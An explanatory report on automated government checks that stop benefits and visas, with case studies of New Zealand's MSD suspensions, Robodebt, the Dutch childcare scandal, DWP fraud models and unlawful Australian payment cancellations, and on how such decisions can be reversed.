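# Automated conditions on access to essential services, and how to keep them reversible

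## What conditional access systems are and what reversing them means

A conditional access system automatically checks whether a person meets a condition and grants or withholds a service accordingly. A ticket gate is a simple example. These systems become a matter of public policy when a government sets the condition and the service is essential, meaning a person cannot reasonably do without it. Essential services include income support, health cover, payments, work and travel. Many governments now run such checks in software, and the result often takes effect before any official has looked at the case.

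In a hypothetical case, a New Zealander lives on the Supported Living Payment, a benefit for people whose health or disability limits their work. In 2026 the Ministry of Social Development (MSD) asks her to confirm her circumstances. She returns the paper form on time, but MSD has a backlog and doesn't process it by the deadline, so her payment stops. According to MSD's *Findings of review into suspension of some payments* (2026), the ministry suspended the main benefit of 2,460 people because it had fallen behind with its own paperwork. Some got it back before the next payment fell due. The arrears averaged NZ$390.

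### The four steps

An error can occur at any of the four steps in a case like this: identifying the person, testing the condition, carrying out the result, and hearing any objection.

Identification links a living person to a record. Someone who cannot prove who she is will fail every later test, however well she qualifies.

The test comes next, and it rarely measures the actual condition set by law. Software cannot observe whether a woman is still too ill to work, so here it checks whether a form was processed by a certain date, and the form can be missing while she is still ill. Even a very clear rule changes when it is turned into software. *Inside Baseball* (Wang, Kamino and colleagues, 2026) studies the camera system that Major League Baseball uses to judge whether a pitch has passed through the strike zone, an area that the rulebook defines by home plate and the batter's body. The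 league needed seven years to work out how to automate that judgment, and the zone that the cameras enforced in 2025 still differed from the rulebook's. Umpires had always applied a zone of their own, and the league also had to weigh technical limits, money and the habits of the game. The paper concludes that people should treat such a technology as the rule itself, not as an approximation of it. This is close to literally true for someone on a benefit, because the coded condition determines whether the payments stop.

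The result of a test can take effect without any further decision. The entry that records a failed test can also stop the payment or cancel the permit, and the effects then spread to people who never saw the test. An Australian case shows this, and also how badly an objection can be handled. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025) describes "Mr D", a father of two who held a bridging visa while his application for a protection visa was pending. One division of a tribunal had ruled for him and sent his application back to the immigration department. A second division then noted that it had no jurisdiction because the first had already dealt with his case. The department recorded the lack of jurisdiction but not the reason for it, and that entry triggered the automatic cancellation of his bridging visa in October 2023.

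Mr D's employer suspended him, and his family lost its only income for more than two months. His lawyer sent the department the tribunal's decision, which settled the point. The department told him to apply again, rejected his next two applications, and told him that nobody could review a decision once it was made and that he should stop complaining. His third application succeeded. At every stage the department had information that showed the cancellation was unlawful, but did not check it.

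In most conditional access systems, a machine decides first, and the person affected then has to find a human to review the decision. Baseball chose the opposite order, in which the umpire makes the call and a team may appeal to the machine. Wang and colleagues report that in the league's 2024 survey, only 8 per cent of players and coaches and 23 per cent of fans wanted the machine to make every call.

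### Enforcement in advance and after the fact

Most law is enforced after a person acts, when an official or a court must notice the act, take up the case and prove it. A conditional access system can instead enforce a condition in advance, because the service does not work until the condition is met. In *Code version 2.0*, the American legal scholar Lessig (2006) illustrates the difference with a neighbour's empty house. Under the law of trespass, an intruder can "play and then pay", in Lessig's phrase, because punishment comes after he enters, whereas a locked door keeps him from entering.

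Lessig points out that a law has no effect without police, prosecutors and judges, each of whom may hesitate, while a lock keeps working without them until someone stops it. His example is the nuclear missile silo. The original design relied on crews to obey a launch order, and the army found in tests that this was unreliable. Wiring every missile to one button would fix that, but it would also remove the soldier who might refuse for good reason.

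For a benefit, the difference is who has to wait and who must start the dispute. If an agency pays first and suspects an error later, it has to write to the recipient, make its case and recover the money, and she has something to live on in the meantime. If the agency stops the payment first, she has to make the case without that income, and delay hurts her rather than the agency. The US Supreme Court addressed this problem as early as 1970, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, by requiring a hearing before the state cuts a person's benefits.

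An automated system can still enforce a rule after the offence rather than in advance. Stanford CIS (2010), a centre for internet law, describes how several scholars distinguish traffic-light cameras, which make detection and punishment more likely, from speed bumps, which make the offence itself difficult. A driver whom the camera wrongly reports can still get to work and contest the charge in court later.

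*Tethered Appliances, Software as Service, and Perfect Enforcement*, by another legal scholar, Zittrain (2008), gives the fullest account of what is lost when nobody can act first and argue later. One loss is mercy. A law can threaten a stiff penalty to make people obey, and a judge can still quietly spare someone who broke it under duress, but the judge has no such chance when a system blocks the transaction. Enforcement also no longer depends on officials, banks and landlords, who may be reluctant to enforce a rule and can delay or report an abuse. Mistakes become harder to escape too. Zittrain describes a service, sponsored by the US government to help Iranians get around censorship, that screened out pornography by blocking any web address containing "ass", and so blocked usembassy.state.gov.

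Courts can also lose chances to review rules, because many legal challenges begin when someone breaks a rule and argues that it is invalid. Kolt (2026) warns in *Superintelligence and Law* that near-total automated enforcement could penalise such people before they can bring their challenge to court.

Zittrain grants that these arguments have limits. Few people would defend a freedom to commit murder because it leaves room for moral choice, and one can fairly answer that someone who dislikes a law should campaign to repeal it, not rely on its being hard to enforce. The case against enforcement in advance is strongest where acting late does little harm and wrongly blocking someone does a lot. That is often true of essential services, but often not of theft by organised gangs, where the money is gone within hours.

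### False positives

A false positive is someone whom a check wrongly flags as ineligible, fraudulent or non-compliant. Mr D was one, as was every New Zealander who returned the form on time but still lost a payment.

A check can be right about nearly everyone and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. In an invented example, 1,000 people in a population of 100,000 are ineligible, and a check catches 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest. It flags 900 people correctly and 1,980 wrongly, so about 69 per cent of those flagged are false positives. This proportion rises as the thing the check looks for becomes rarer. Some real systems have done worse. *Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026) describes one in Michigan where an audit found that 93 per cent of the fraud accusations were wrong.

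A system can treat people badly without producing a false positive if it correctly applies a faulty rule. In New Zealand, a second group of 16,270 people, on state and veterans' pensions, lost a winter heating supplement in the same months. The ministry had never meant a missed review to stop that supplement, but the Act contained no such exemption. For a pensioner who really had missed the deadline, the software applied the law correctly, so checking her file would not have revealed the fault in the rule.

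### Three levels of reversal

Reversal can apply to a decision, a rule or a whole system. Reversing a decision restores one person's access and makes up for what they lost. Reversing a rule changes the condition that the system applies, in both law and software. Reversing a system means no longer using it while continuing the service it controlled. Each kind of reversal can be judged by how long it takes, how much it costs and how fully it restores the earlier situation.

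| Level | Time taken | Cost | How fully the earlier position returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | From the loss of the service to its return | Staff time to find and check the case; the person's own effort and expense | Arrears, other losses that the stop caused, a corrected record |
| Rule | From the first warning until law and software both carry the new condition | Drafting, recoding, testing, retraining | Whether the change also reaches people whom the old rule has already hit |
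| System | From the choice to stop until the service runs without it | Replacement checks, staff, contracts, any fraud that now gets through | Whether another way to obtain the service still exists, and whether anyone reopens past decisions |

The New Zealand case illustrates the first two rows. A staff member asked about the missing winter payments on 30 April, two days after the season's payments began. Senior leaders did not learn the full extent of the problem until 13 August, fifteen weeks later, according to News Wire's *Winter energy payment error was raised inside MSD in April* (2026). Meanwhile, staff, clients and members of parliament kept asking, and Waatea News' *MSD Knew Within Two Days* reports that they were told the system was working as the legislation intended. This was accurate, but the error was in the rule, and the ministry was treating each query as a possible error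 in a single decision.

Reversal took more work because the ministry's reporting could not show whom the backlog had harmed, so staff went through about 51,000 client files one at a time. The ministry repaid an estimated NZ$850,000 in main benefits and NZ$1.7 million in supplementary help, but Waatea News points out that the Social Security Act provides no compensation for a wrongful suspension. Someone who had borrowed to cover the rent got the benefit back but was not compensated for the interest on the loan. Similarly, the department restored Mr D's visa without an apology, and did not tell him that a compensation scheme existed until the Commonwealth Ombudsman recommended that it do so.

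Returning money to someone falsely accused of fraud is only a partial reversal if the accusation stays on record. Gilman, who teaches law at the University of Baltimore, writes that remedies for false fraud accusations tend to arrive years after the harm, and that the accusation can remain as a permanent data point and affect the person's later chances of getting a home or a job.

Fixing a problem at one level does not fix it at the next. A ministry can correct thousands of decisions while the rule goes on producing new ones. A parliament can change a rule while the software still applies the old one. This happened in Australia, where iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system* reports that nobody coded a discretion the law had added in 2022. According to *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), on the use of AI in American government, judges can usually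 set an unlawful action aside, send it back to the agency or order a specific correction. The paper warns that these case-by-case remedies may not be enough where the fault lies in an agency's lack of capacity or its dependence on a supplier. Withdrawing a whole system is rarer, and tends to get harder as the system ages because of entrenchment, in which removing a system becomes more difficult than keeping it, whatever its merits. New Zealand did not attempt it and continues its annual checks with more staff.

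### Why governments build them

There are good reasons for regular checks. People's circumstances change, so a benefit that was right last year may be too high or too low now. New Zealand's law requires a check at least every 52 weeks, for about 330,000 people a year. MSD says the purpose is to pay people at the right rate and make sure they get what they are entitled to. Early results partly support this rationale, as around 80 per cent of those who replied had a change to report, while the ministry had expected a third. Checks that prevent overpayments also spare recipients from having to repay them later.

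According to News Wire's *Ministers told Parliament no benefits were cut* (2026), the note accompanying the New Zealand bill said that automated decisions would free frontline staff for other work. In the first year the opposite happened, because only about 46 per cent of the reviews came in digitally and most needed a person to process them. The ministry still expects this work to shrink once its records are up to date, which is plausible, but its earlier forecast of the workload was wrong.

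Fraud is the strongest argument for automating these checks. Even Gilman, a severe critic of automated fraud detection, cites an official estimate that thieves took between $100 billion and $135 billion in American unemployment benefits during the pandemic, or 11 to 15 per cent of everything paid. Criminal groups took much of this by using stolen identities and bots to file claims in several states at once. Human examiners could not have kept pace. Gilman objects that the resulting checks fall mostly on ordinary claimants, whose errors are usually honest.

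Some scholars also expect machines to be fairer than people. Zittrain observes that a camera does not let a driver off because of race or wealth, and Stanford CIS lists several legal academics who favour building rules into the environment because it discriminates less or works better. This reasoning holds for a camera at a junction but is much less certain for a system that learns whom to flag from past enforcement. Gilman cites studies in which such systems wrongly accused Black and other marginalised claimants more often than other claimants.

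### Four fields

Governments have built or proposed conditional access systems mainly in four fields. Welfare agencies use them to flag, stop and reclaim payments. In China, a court or agency can put a person on a blacklist, and other bodies then refuse that person services unrelated to the original offence. Programmable money would build the condition into the currency itself, limiting where, when or on what the holder can spend it. Digital identity moves the condition to the first of the four steps. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group that opposes Britain's planned digital identity scheme, likens digital identity to a key that can close doors to essential services as well as open them.

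## How welfare systems flag, stop and reclaim payments

A welfare agency usually checks for overpayments by comparing records and applying a rule or a risk score. It then flags suspect claims and asks for evidence. If the evidence does not arrive, it suspends the payment, and later it may bill the claimant for what it believes it overpaid. The claimant can appeal, but often only after the money has stopped.

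### From a data match to a debt

Data matching compares two organizations' records about the same person, such as the earnings a woman declared to the benefit agency and the earnings her employer reported to the tax office. If the two figures differ, she may have hidden income, but her employer may also have reported a different pay period, or the system may have matched her to someone with a similar name.

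The agency then decides which claims to pursue, using either a fixed rule or a model trained on past cases. A fixed rule might flag everyone whose taxed earnings exceed their declared earnings by more than a set amount. Anyone who has the rule can work out by hand why they were flagged, and a mistake in it affects everyone in the same position. To train a model, developers feed in old claims with their outcomes, and the software calculates a weight for each detail, such as age or type of tenancy, based on how strongly it was associated with a bad outcome. It then uses these weights to score new claims. A model can pick up patterns that nobody thought to write down, but a high score is hard to contest because it means only that the claimant resembles people whose claims went wrong, which she can hardly disprove.

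A score may affect a claimant before anyone accuses her of anything. *Inside the UK's Poverty Panopticon*, by the British civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against these tools, describes software that one in three local councils once used to score applications for help with rent and council tax. Applicants with low scores might only have to send copies of their documents, while those with high scores had to produce originals and could get a home visit. Officers could raise a score in some circumstances, but could not lower one that looked wrong.

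Claimants who don't answer a request for evidence can lose more money than the suspected error involved. Local Government Lawyer's *Council agrees to pay £19k in housing benefit after unlawful termination* describes the case of a woman in the London borough of Wandsworth. The council asked her for proof of income and more than a year of calculations for Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit. When she did not provide them, it ended her housing benefit, and she fell more than £20,000 behind with her rent. She had to ask the council to review the decision for official error, and the next step if it refused was a court challenge. Her lawyer suspected that a government algorithm had prompted the council's original review of her claim.

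An appeal helps less when nobody can explain why the system flagged someone. Gilman calls hearings essentially useless while the system remains a black box, and adds that even a good hearing deals with only one person's case, though the fault may affect thousands.

### Why most flags can be wrong

False positives are a particular problem for fraud models because fraud is rare in most benefits. Suppose an agency has 1,000,000 claims and 10,000 of them (1 per cent) are fraudulent. Its model flags 80 per cent of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the 990,000 honest ones. That makes 8,000 correct flags and 49,500 false ones. Only about 14 per cent of the flags are correct, and the model misses 2,000 fraudulent claims.

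In general, if *p* is the share of claims that are fraudulent, *c* the share of fraud the model catches and *w* the share of honest claims it wrongly flags, then:

share of flags that are correct = *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*w*)

In this example, catching every fraud would raise the share of flags that are correct only from 14 to 17 per cent. Cutting *w*, the share of honest claims wrongly flagged, from 5 to 0.5 per cent would raise it to 62 per cent. An agency that wants to accuse fewer innocent people should therefore focus on lowering *w*, even if it catches slightly less fraud.

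The same model finds fraud 14 times as often as picking claims at random, which would find it once in a hundred. An agency can therefore truthfully report that its model far outperforms chance even though six out of seven flags fall on honest people. The 49,500 false positives take up some staff time if an official takes a quick look at each file before any payment stops, but if payments stop first, those households lose their income.

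### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme caused harm through a fixed rule, not a learned model. From 2015 the government compared each person's annual income in tax records with the fortnightly income they had declared while on benefit. Staff had previously investigated mismatches and could ask employers for records. Under Robodebt, the government asked recipients to explain the mismatches, sometimes years later, when they no longer had their payslips. If recipients did not reply or could not produce payslips, the software divided their annual income by 26 and treated the result as their income in every fortnight.

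For example, a woman might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of a year, A$26,000 in total, then live on benefit for the second half and correctly report no income. Averaging makes it appear that she earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year. Under simplified rules, with a benefit of A$600 a fortnight that falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, this apparent income would reduce each payment by A$450. After 13 fortnights on benefit, she would appear to owe A$5,850 when she owes nothing. Averaging also understates what she earned while working, but this doesn't cancel the error, because she drew no benefit in those months.

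In a case like this, the tax figure and the division were both correct. The error was treating an average as evidence of what someone earned in a particular fortnight. That is reliable only for people with steady pay, and many people on benefits have irregular work.

From 2017, a tribunal member ruled in individual cases that averaging income could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, so no higher court ruled on the method. It accepted the reversal of those decisions but went on averaging everyone else's income. It gave way only in November 2019, when it conceded in the Federal Court that a debt it had raised against one recipient, Deanna Amato, was unlawful.

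In May 2020 the government promised to refund A$721 million on 470,000 debts. In 2021 the Federal Court approved a class action settlement that added A$112 million, including legal costs. The judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million of it. A royal commission reported in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal", and that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before it began, that averaging did not fit the law. The commission also heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debts. The claimants then sought to reopen the settlement using the commission's evidence. In September 2025, ten years after the scheme began and almost six years after conceding the point of law, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation, subject to the court's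 approval.

### What a model learns from past investigations

A model trained on past cases can avoid Robodebt's particular mistake, but it reproduces the habits of the people who investigated those cases. An agency knows whether a claim was correct only if someone has looked into it, and investigators rarely choose claims at random.

Suppose two districts each have 100,000 claims, of which 2 per cent are fraudulent. Investigators have checked 20 per cent of the claims in the first district and 5 per cent in the second, and found every fraud among them. That gives 400 known frauds in the first district and 100 in the second. If developers train a model on these results and treat unchecked claims as honest, the first district looks four times as fraudulent, and the model sends more investigators there. They find more fraud, which goes into the next round of training and seems to confirm the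 pattern.

Developers can correct for this by counting only the claims that someone checked, which gives 2 per cent for both districts, provided that investigators picked those claims at random within each district. The agency can also keep checking a random sample of the claims that the model does not flag. This takes staff time and finds little fraud, but without it nobody can tell what the model misses.

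The recorded outcomes may also be wrong, because an official may have refused an honest claim or a claimant may have given up. *DWP accounts reveal algorithm used to stop Universal Credit payments*, by the British legal charity Public Law Project, warns that historic data may be inaccurate or carry human bias that a machine then makes worse. Removing a sensitive detail such as nationality does not solve this if other details in the data correlate with it.

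### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Netherlands combined a model of this kind with an extremely harsh rule. The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefit in advance and settles the amount after the year ends. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications for risk of error, based partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials examined the highest-scoring applications but could not see what had raised the scores. Separately, investigators pursued whole groups of parents for using the same childminding agency. The authority often stopped a family's benefit while it investigated.

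Parents had to pay part of the childcare costs. A parent who could not prove she had paid her full share lost the benefit for the whole year. If a family received €10,000 and could document €800 of a €1,000 contribution, the authority could demand all €10,000 back. It also classed many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which barred them from repaying in affordable instalments. Appeals seldom helped, because the country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019.

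The model therefore accounts for only part of the scandal. Officials used it to help choose whom to examine, and it exposed people without Dutch nationality to more scrutiny, but a missing receipt led to a ruinous debt because of the rule. An unbiased model would have spread those debts more evenly across the population, but they would still have been unfair.

A parliamentary committee called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. The government promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim. Early estimates were of about 26,000 affected parents, but around 70,000 eventually applied. By 2025 the authority had recognised more than 40,000 of them, many of whom were still waiting for a decision on losses above the standard sum, such as a home or a business. Reversing the decisions took far longer than making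 them because the state had to establish what had happened to each family separately.

### Britain's housing benefit model

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) scores everyone who receives housing benefit, a rent subsidy paid by local councils. *Appendix A*, DWP's guidance to councils, describes a fairly simple statistical model. One set of equations estimates how likely a claim is to end or shrink, and another estimates by how much. The inputs include the claimant's age, gender, savings, type of tenancy and number of dependants. DWP then marks the 400,000 highest-scoring claims for a full review.

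That number is a quota that stays the same however many claims are wrong. The model is also designed to find only claims that should be reduced. DWP's reason is that undetected reductions are far larger in total than undetected increases, and that counting both would complicate the measure. A reviewer who finds an underpayment should still correct it. The model does not take account of recent reviews, so someone who has just passed one can stay near the top of the list, and their council has to decide whether to skip them.

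In the pilot, 68 per cent of high-risk claims involved an overpayment. According to Big Brother Watch, which obtained DWP's data, only 34 per cent of reviews led to a change in payment once the scheme was in general use. Over three years, almost 380,000 people who were receiving the right amount went through a review. The headline figure of 200,000 counts only the needless reviews beyond the number DWP expected from the pilot. These figures are consistent if councils carried out about 575,000 reviews. At the pilot's rate, some 184,000 of these would have found nothing, nearly 200,000 fewer than the actual number. In *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024), Big Brother Watch estimates that about £4.4 million was spent on needless checks.

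A hit rate of one in three is not bad for a screening tool, and much better than the 14 per cent in the worked example. Most of these flags concerned possible errors rather than accusations of fraud. A false flag means an unpleasant letter and some paperwork for someone who replies on time. Someone who doesn't reply may have her benefit suspended and then cancelled. Big Brother Watch reports that this has happened to thousands of people.

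DWP's guidance allows councils to count a claim cancelled because the claimant didn't reply as a successful review. The 34 per cent may therefore include people who were fully entitled to their benefit but missed a letter. Since the model predicts which claims will end, it may also partly be picking out people who don't reply to letters, which can result from illness or poor English as easily as from wrongdoing.

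### The Universal Credit advances model

New claimants wait about five weeks for their first Universal Credit payment and can ask for an advance, which they later repay. Fraudsters exploited these advances. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) says government auditors reported in 2020 about 100,000 suspected fraudulent claims, worth between £98 million and £147 million, in the 18 months after online applications opened. DWP responded with a range of controls, including a machine learning model that scores each request before payment. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* reports that DWP trained the model on historical claimant data and fraud referrals, so it learned partly from officials' earlier choices about whom to refer.

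The design has several good features. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), an employee decides every high-risk request without seeing the score or knowing that the model sent the case. The same employees also receive a random sample of low-risk requests, which discourages them from assuming that every case is suspicious. A refusal does not end the underlying benefit claim, and the person can ask for an advance again.

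The same document contains DWP's first detailed public figures on bias, covering the year to March 2025. It compares how often the model referred different groups and how often those referrals were correct, meaning that the employee then refused the advance.

| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral was correct | DWP's reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 times | 1.21 times | Consistent |
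| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 times | 0.86 times | Needs attention |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 times | 0.58 times | Needs attention |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 times | 0.97 times | Needs attention |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 times | 0.24 times | Good |
| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 times | 0.55 times | Good |

The model was 49 times more likely to refer people aged 66 and over than those aged 35 to 44. The older group made up only 0.1 per cent of the cases, so DWP is right to advise caution about that figure. The result for people aged 55 to 65 is more troubling, because the model referred them nearly three times as often but was right about them little more than half as often.

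DWP is satisfied with a result when both ratios point the same way, but a group can pass this test even when flags on it are much less reliable. Couples pass because the model referred them slightly less often and was also right about them less often, yet a flag on a couple was only about a quarter as likely to be correct as a flag on a single person. People with an illness also pass, though flags on them were about half as reliable as flags on others. By contrast, flags on non-UK nationals were about as reliable as flags on UK nationals, but non-UK nationals were flagged so much more often that an honest foreign applicant was more than twice as likely to face a check.

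The IMA (2026), a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in Britain, inspected the model and accepted DWP's assurance that nationality, "or similar", is not a risk factor in it. The disparity could still occur, because a model can single out a group through other details its members tend to share. DWP could not test for disparities by race, sex or disability because too few of the people flagged had answered its optional equality questions. Amnesty International objected, in evidence to parliament quoted by Trendall, that DWP may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination".

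### DWP's defence

DWP concluded that the model remained reasonable and proportionate, and promised to retrain it. The department argues that it has a duty to protect public money and that the alternative, demanding full evidence from everyone, would burden all honest claimants. It says the model is about three times as good at finding fraud as a random check, a human always decides, and honest applicants whom the model flags typically wait one extra day.

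The point about burden is sound. The comparison with a random check is accurate, but it is weak evidence about false positives. DWP estimates that fraud and error in advances came to between nothing and £60 million in 2024–25, out of £0.8 billion paid, or at most 7.5 per cent. If that top share also held for the number of requests, a model 2.9 times better than chance would be right about 22 per cent of the time, and nearly four in five of its flags would fall on legitimate requests. This is a rough guide, because DWP's estimate covers only money that got past its controls. DWP has published ratios, but the share of flags that were wrong would measure the problem directly.

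Human review protects people here more than in schemes where the official sees an alarming score. But DWP measures the model's accuracy by how often its staff refuse the applicants it refers, so an honest applicant who is refused because she cannot produce the right document counts as a correct referral. The one-day delay is a median for people who were eventually approved, so it excludes anyone wrongly refused and does not show how long the slowest cases took. Still, the harm seems small for most people, and much less than that of a Robodebt notice.

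The savings are also small. In the letter *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, the department's most senior official put them at less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 refused requests (Schofield, 2025). He credited DWP's controls as a whole with preventing much more. That may be right, but DWP does not check a random sample of advances to measure fraud precisely, and its estimates for 2021–22 (£20 million to £85 million) and 2024–25 (£0 to £60 million) overlap. When Trendall asked in 2026 whether the model had saved more than it cost, the department did not say. It spent around £70 million over three years on advanced analytics, including other tools.

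Staff who review claims have saved far more than the advances model. The National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* credits the model with £4.4 million and Targeted Case Review, in which about 6,000 people check existing Universal Credit claims, with £581 million by March 2025. The figures are not directly comparable, because the model covers only small loans while the reviews cover the whole benefit, and the £581 million does not deduct the reviewers' wages.

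DWP has kept much of the detail secret, arguing that fraudsters could use it. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* describes an earlier internal analysis, released only after a freedom of information request, that found disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. When DWP eventually published an official transparency record for the advances model, it blacked out 17 fields. Secrecy makes sense for the exact inputs and weights, but a fraudster would probably gain little from knowing how many honest people the model flags. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* calls for a halt to any tool with unexplained bias. That goes further than the known harm from the advances model seems to justify, and publishing the error rates would be much less disruptive for DWP.

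In October 2026 a member of parliament asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation since 2023, how many of those referrals were correct, and how the results differed between groups. DWP's reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave none of these numbers. DWP said it does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", which can be true even though the advances model sends requests to staff who may refuse them. It also said benefit fraud had fallen to 2.2 per cent, from a peak of 3.0 per cent in 2021–22.

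DWP is now extending the approach from advances to the benefit itself. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November that DWP was testing a model to choose claims for Targeted Case Review, with staff still making the decisions. Better selection could spare many people a needless review. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) records that reviewers found errors in 20 per cent of the claims they checked in 2024–25, compared with the 24 per cent DWP had expected, so four out of five households were reviewed and had no error.

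## When the law changes and the software does not: penalties for Australian job seekers

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework penalises people on unemployment benefits who miss compulsory tasks such as job searches and appointments. A largely automated system counts each person's failures and applies a fixed penalty at set points, without using a risk score. In 2022 parliament changed the law behind the harshest of these penalties, but nobody updated the software, which kept cutting off payments under the old rule for more than two years.

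### From a missed appointment to a cancelled payment

The framework began in July 2018. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) sets the policy, and Services Australia pays the benefits and imposes the financial penalties. Most job seekers deal with a provider, an outside organisation contracted to help them find work. The provider sets their tasks and records a demerit when they miss one without a valid reason, such as illness or domestic violence.

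The table follows someone who keeps missing tasks without an accepted reason and whom two reviews find capable of doing them.

| Failure | Zone at the time | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| First | Green | A demerit and a move to the warning zone |
| Second | Warning | A demerit |
| Third | Warning | A demerit and an interview, in which the provider checks whether the tasks suit the person |
| Fourth | Warning | A demerit |
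| Fifth | Warning | A demerit and an assessment by Services Australia, then a move to the penalty zone |
| Sixth | Penalty | Loss of one week's payment |
| Seventh | Penalty | Loss of two weeks' payment |
| Eighth | Penalty | Cancellation; the person must reapply and goes four weeks without payment |

If either review instead finds that the person cannot do the tasks, they return to the green zone. Otherwise, they must meet every requirement for six months in the warning zone or three months in the penalty zone to return. As written, the rules require five failures and two reviews before the first of these penalties.

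A shorter route to cancellation can start with a single failure. DEWR's *Payment cancellation decisions for not meeting a ‘reconnection requirement’ within 4 weeks* explains that a person has five business days to give a valid reason or make up the missed task. If they do neither, the payment stops and a notice sets out how to "reconnect", which may only require contacting the provider. A person who reconnects within four weeks gets the withheld money in full; otherwise, the payment may be cancelled.

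Few job seekers could easily cover a month's expenses without the main unemployment benefit. In 2025 it paid most people between A$715 and A$837 a fortnight, while one research estimate of the poverty line for a single adult was A$978.

### From "must" to "may"

Until April 2022, if an official found that someone in the penalty zone had persistently missed tasks without a reasonable excuse, the government "must" reduce or cancel their payment under the Social Security (Administration) Act. An amendment replaced "must" with "may", so the official also had to decide whether a penalty was the right response. The memorandum accompanying the bill gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day.

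The computer system had no step for deciding whether a payment should stop. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (August 2025), an official investigated whether the person had a reasonable excuse and recorded the answer. If the answer was no, the system cancelled the payment at once. An official therefore took part in every case, but decided only what the old law had required. The ombudsman found the cancellations unlawful because neither the officials nor the software had assessed whether the payment should stop, though some people might have lost it even after a proper decision.

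After an amendment takes effect, a program keeps applying the old rule until someone rewrites it, with no error message to show that the rule is out of date. Here the old and new rules led to the same result whenever cancellation was appropriate, so the output looked normal. A tester could have exposed the gap by entering a person who had no reasonable excuse but whose payment ought to continue, because the program could not continue payment for anyone without a reasonable excuse. Fixing this would have taken more than editing one line, since a discretion needs an official to exercise it, guidance on how to do so and somewhere to record the outcome.

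Between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024, the system made 985 of these cancellations, affecting 964 people. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's second report, *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (December 2025), 46 per cent of the people affected were First Nations people, who made up about 16 per cent of those using the provider service. Almost a quarter of all those affected had a recorded vulnerability, such as mental illness, homelessness or poor literacy.

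### How the error lasted

DEWR told the ombudsman that it had intended the amendment to reflect existing practice, so it planned no change to its procedures. Its policy staff assumed that its lawyers knew how the automation worked, while the lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood the new wording. The lawyers later described the amendments as "never designed to support automation of decisions".

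Services Australia nearly caught the problem in April 2021, when it saw a draft and asked what removing "must" would do. It said a meeting on this and other points was "critically important", and the agencies met four days later. DEWR then repeated that the bill would support existing processes, and Services Australia raised no further concerns. The bill was large and went to parliament a month later.

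Both agencies ran quality checks but assumed that the software followed the law. In fact, the code and the procedures matched each other but were both out of date. DEWR tested new releases against its business rules, the instructions that programmers work from, and the ombudsman could not establish that anyone had compared the system with the Act. Services Australia's reviewers looked for decisions that had no basis in legislation, but they assumed that the automatic cancellations had one.

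Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising DEWR on something else. The department took almost six weeks to ask for formal advice, received a draft in March 2024 and stopped the cancellations on 4 July. The Commonwealth Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have stopped in September, but concluded that DEWR knew enough to act by March and had left job seekers to bear the risk. If cancellations continued at the average rate of about 36 a month, roughly 350 of the 985 came after the lawyers' warning. DEWR did not announce the pause, and it told the ombudsman only in late November.

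A further 45 people had their payments cancelled automatically after the July decision. These cancellations were made under a different section of the Act, which governs the four-week reconnection period, and DEWR did not pause them until 24 September 2024. The software wrongly counted the four weeks from the notice of the original failure instead of the later notice to reconnect, which gave people two days too few to reconnect. DEWR traced the error to December 2020, when it first gave people time to respond before a suspension.

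The date error may have affected far more people than the 964. Economic Justice Australia, whose member centres advise welfare recipients, estimates that about 310,000 people had payments cancelled illegally. The figure appears in the Antipoverty Centre's *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (2026), a joint statement by five advocacy bodies. It probably overstates how many people lost money they should have received, because two more days would have made no difference to someone who had already found a job and stopped responding. But DEWR cannot identify these people from the dates alone.

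Repairs to the software sometimes caused new errors. In April 2020 DEWR's technical staff found a fault that kept people in the penalty zone too long, and a second fault with the same effect was discovered the following year. Together they affected 1,165 people. DEWR did not release the fixes until August and September 2023, and they caused a third fault, which imposed 99 wrong penalties on 73 people. InnovationAus, a technology news site, reported in *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations* that DEWR had repaid more than A$1.2 million to 1,280 people because of such bugs.

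In June 2025 the consultancy Deloitte completed a review of the system for DEWR. Deloitte found that the software was increasingly unstable and could not give assurance that the software's decisions were sound. InnovationAus reported in *Australia’s automated compliance tech a global outlier* that Deloitte also compared the framework with systems in other countries, which mostly used automation for analysis and left far more of the enforcement to people.

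### The missing safeguard

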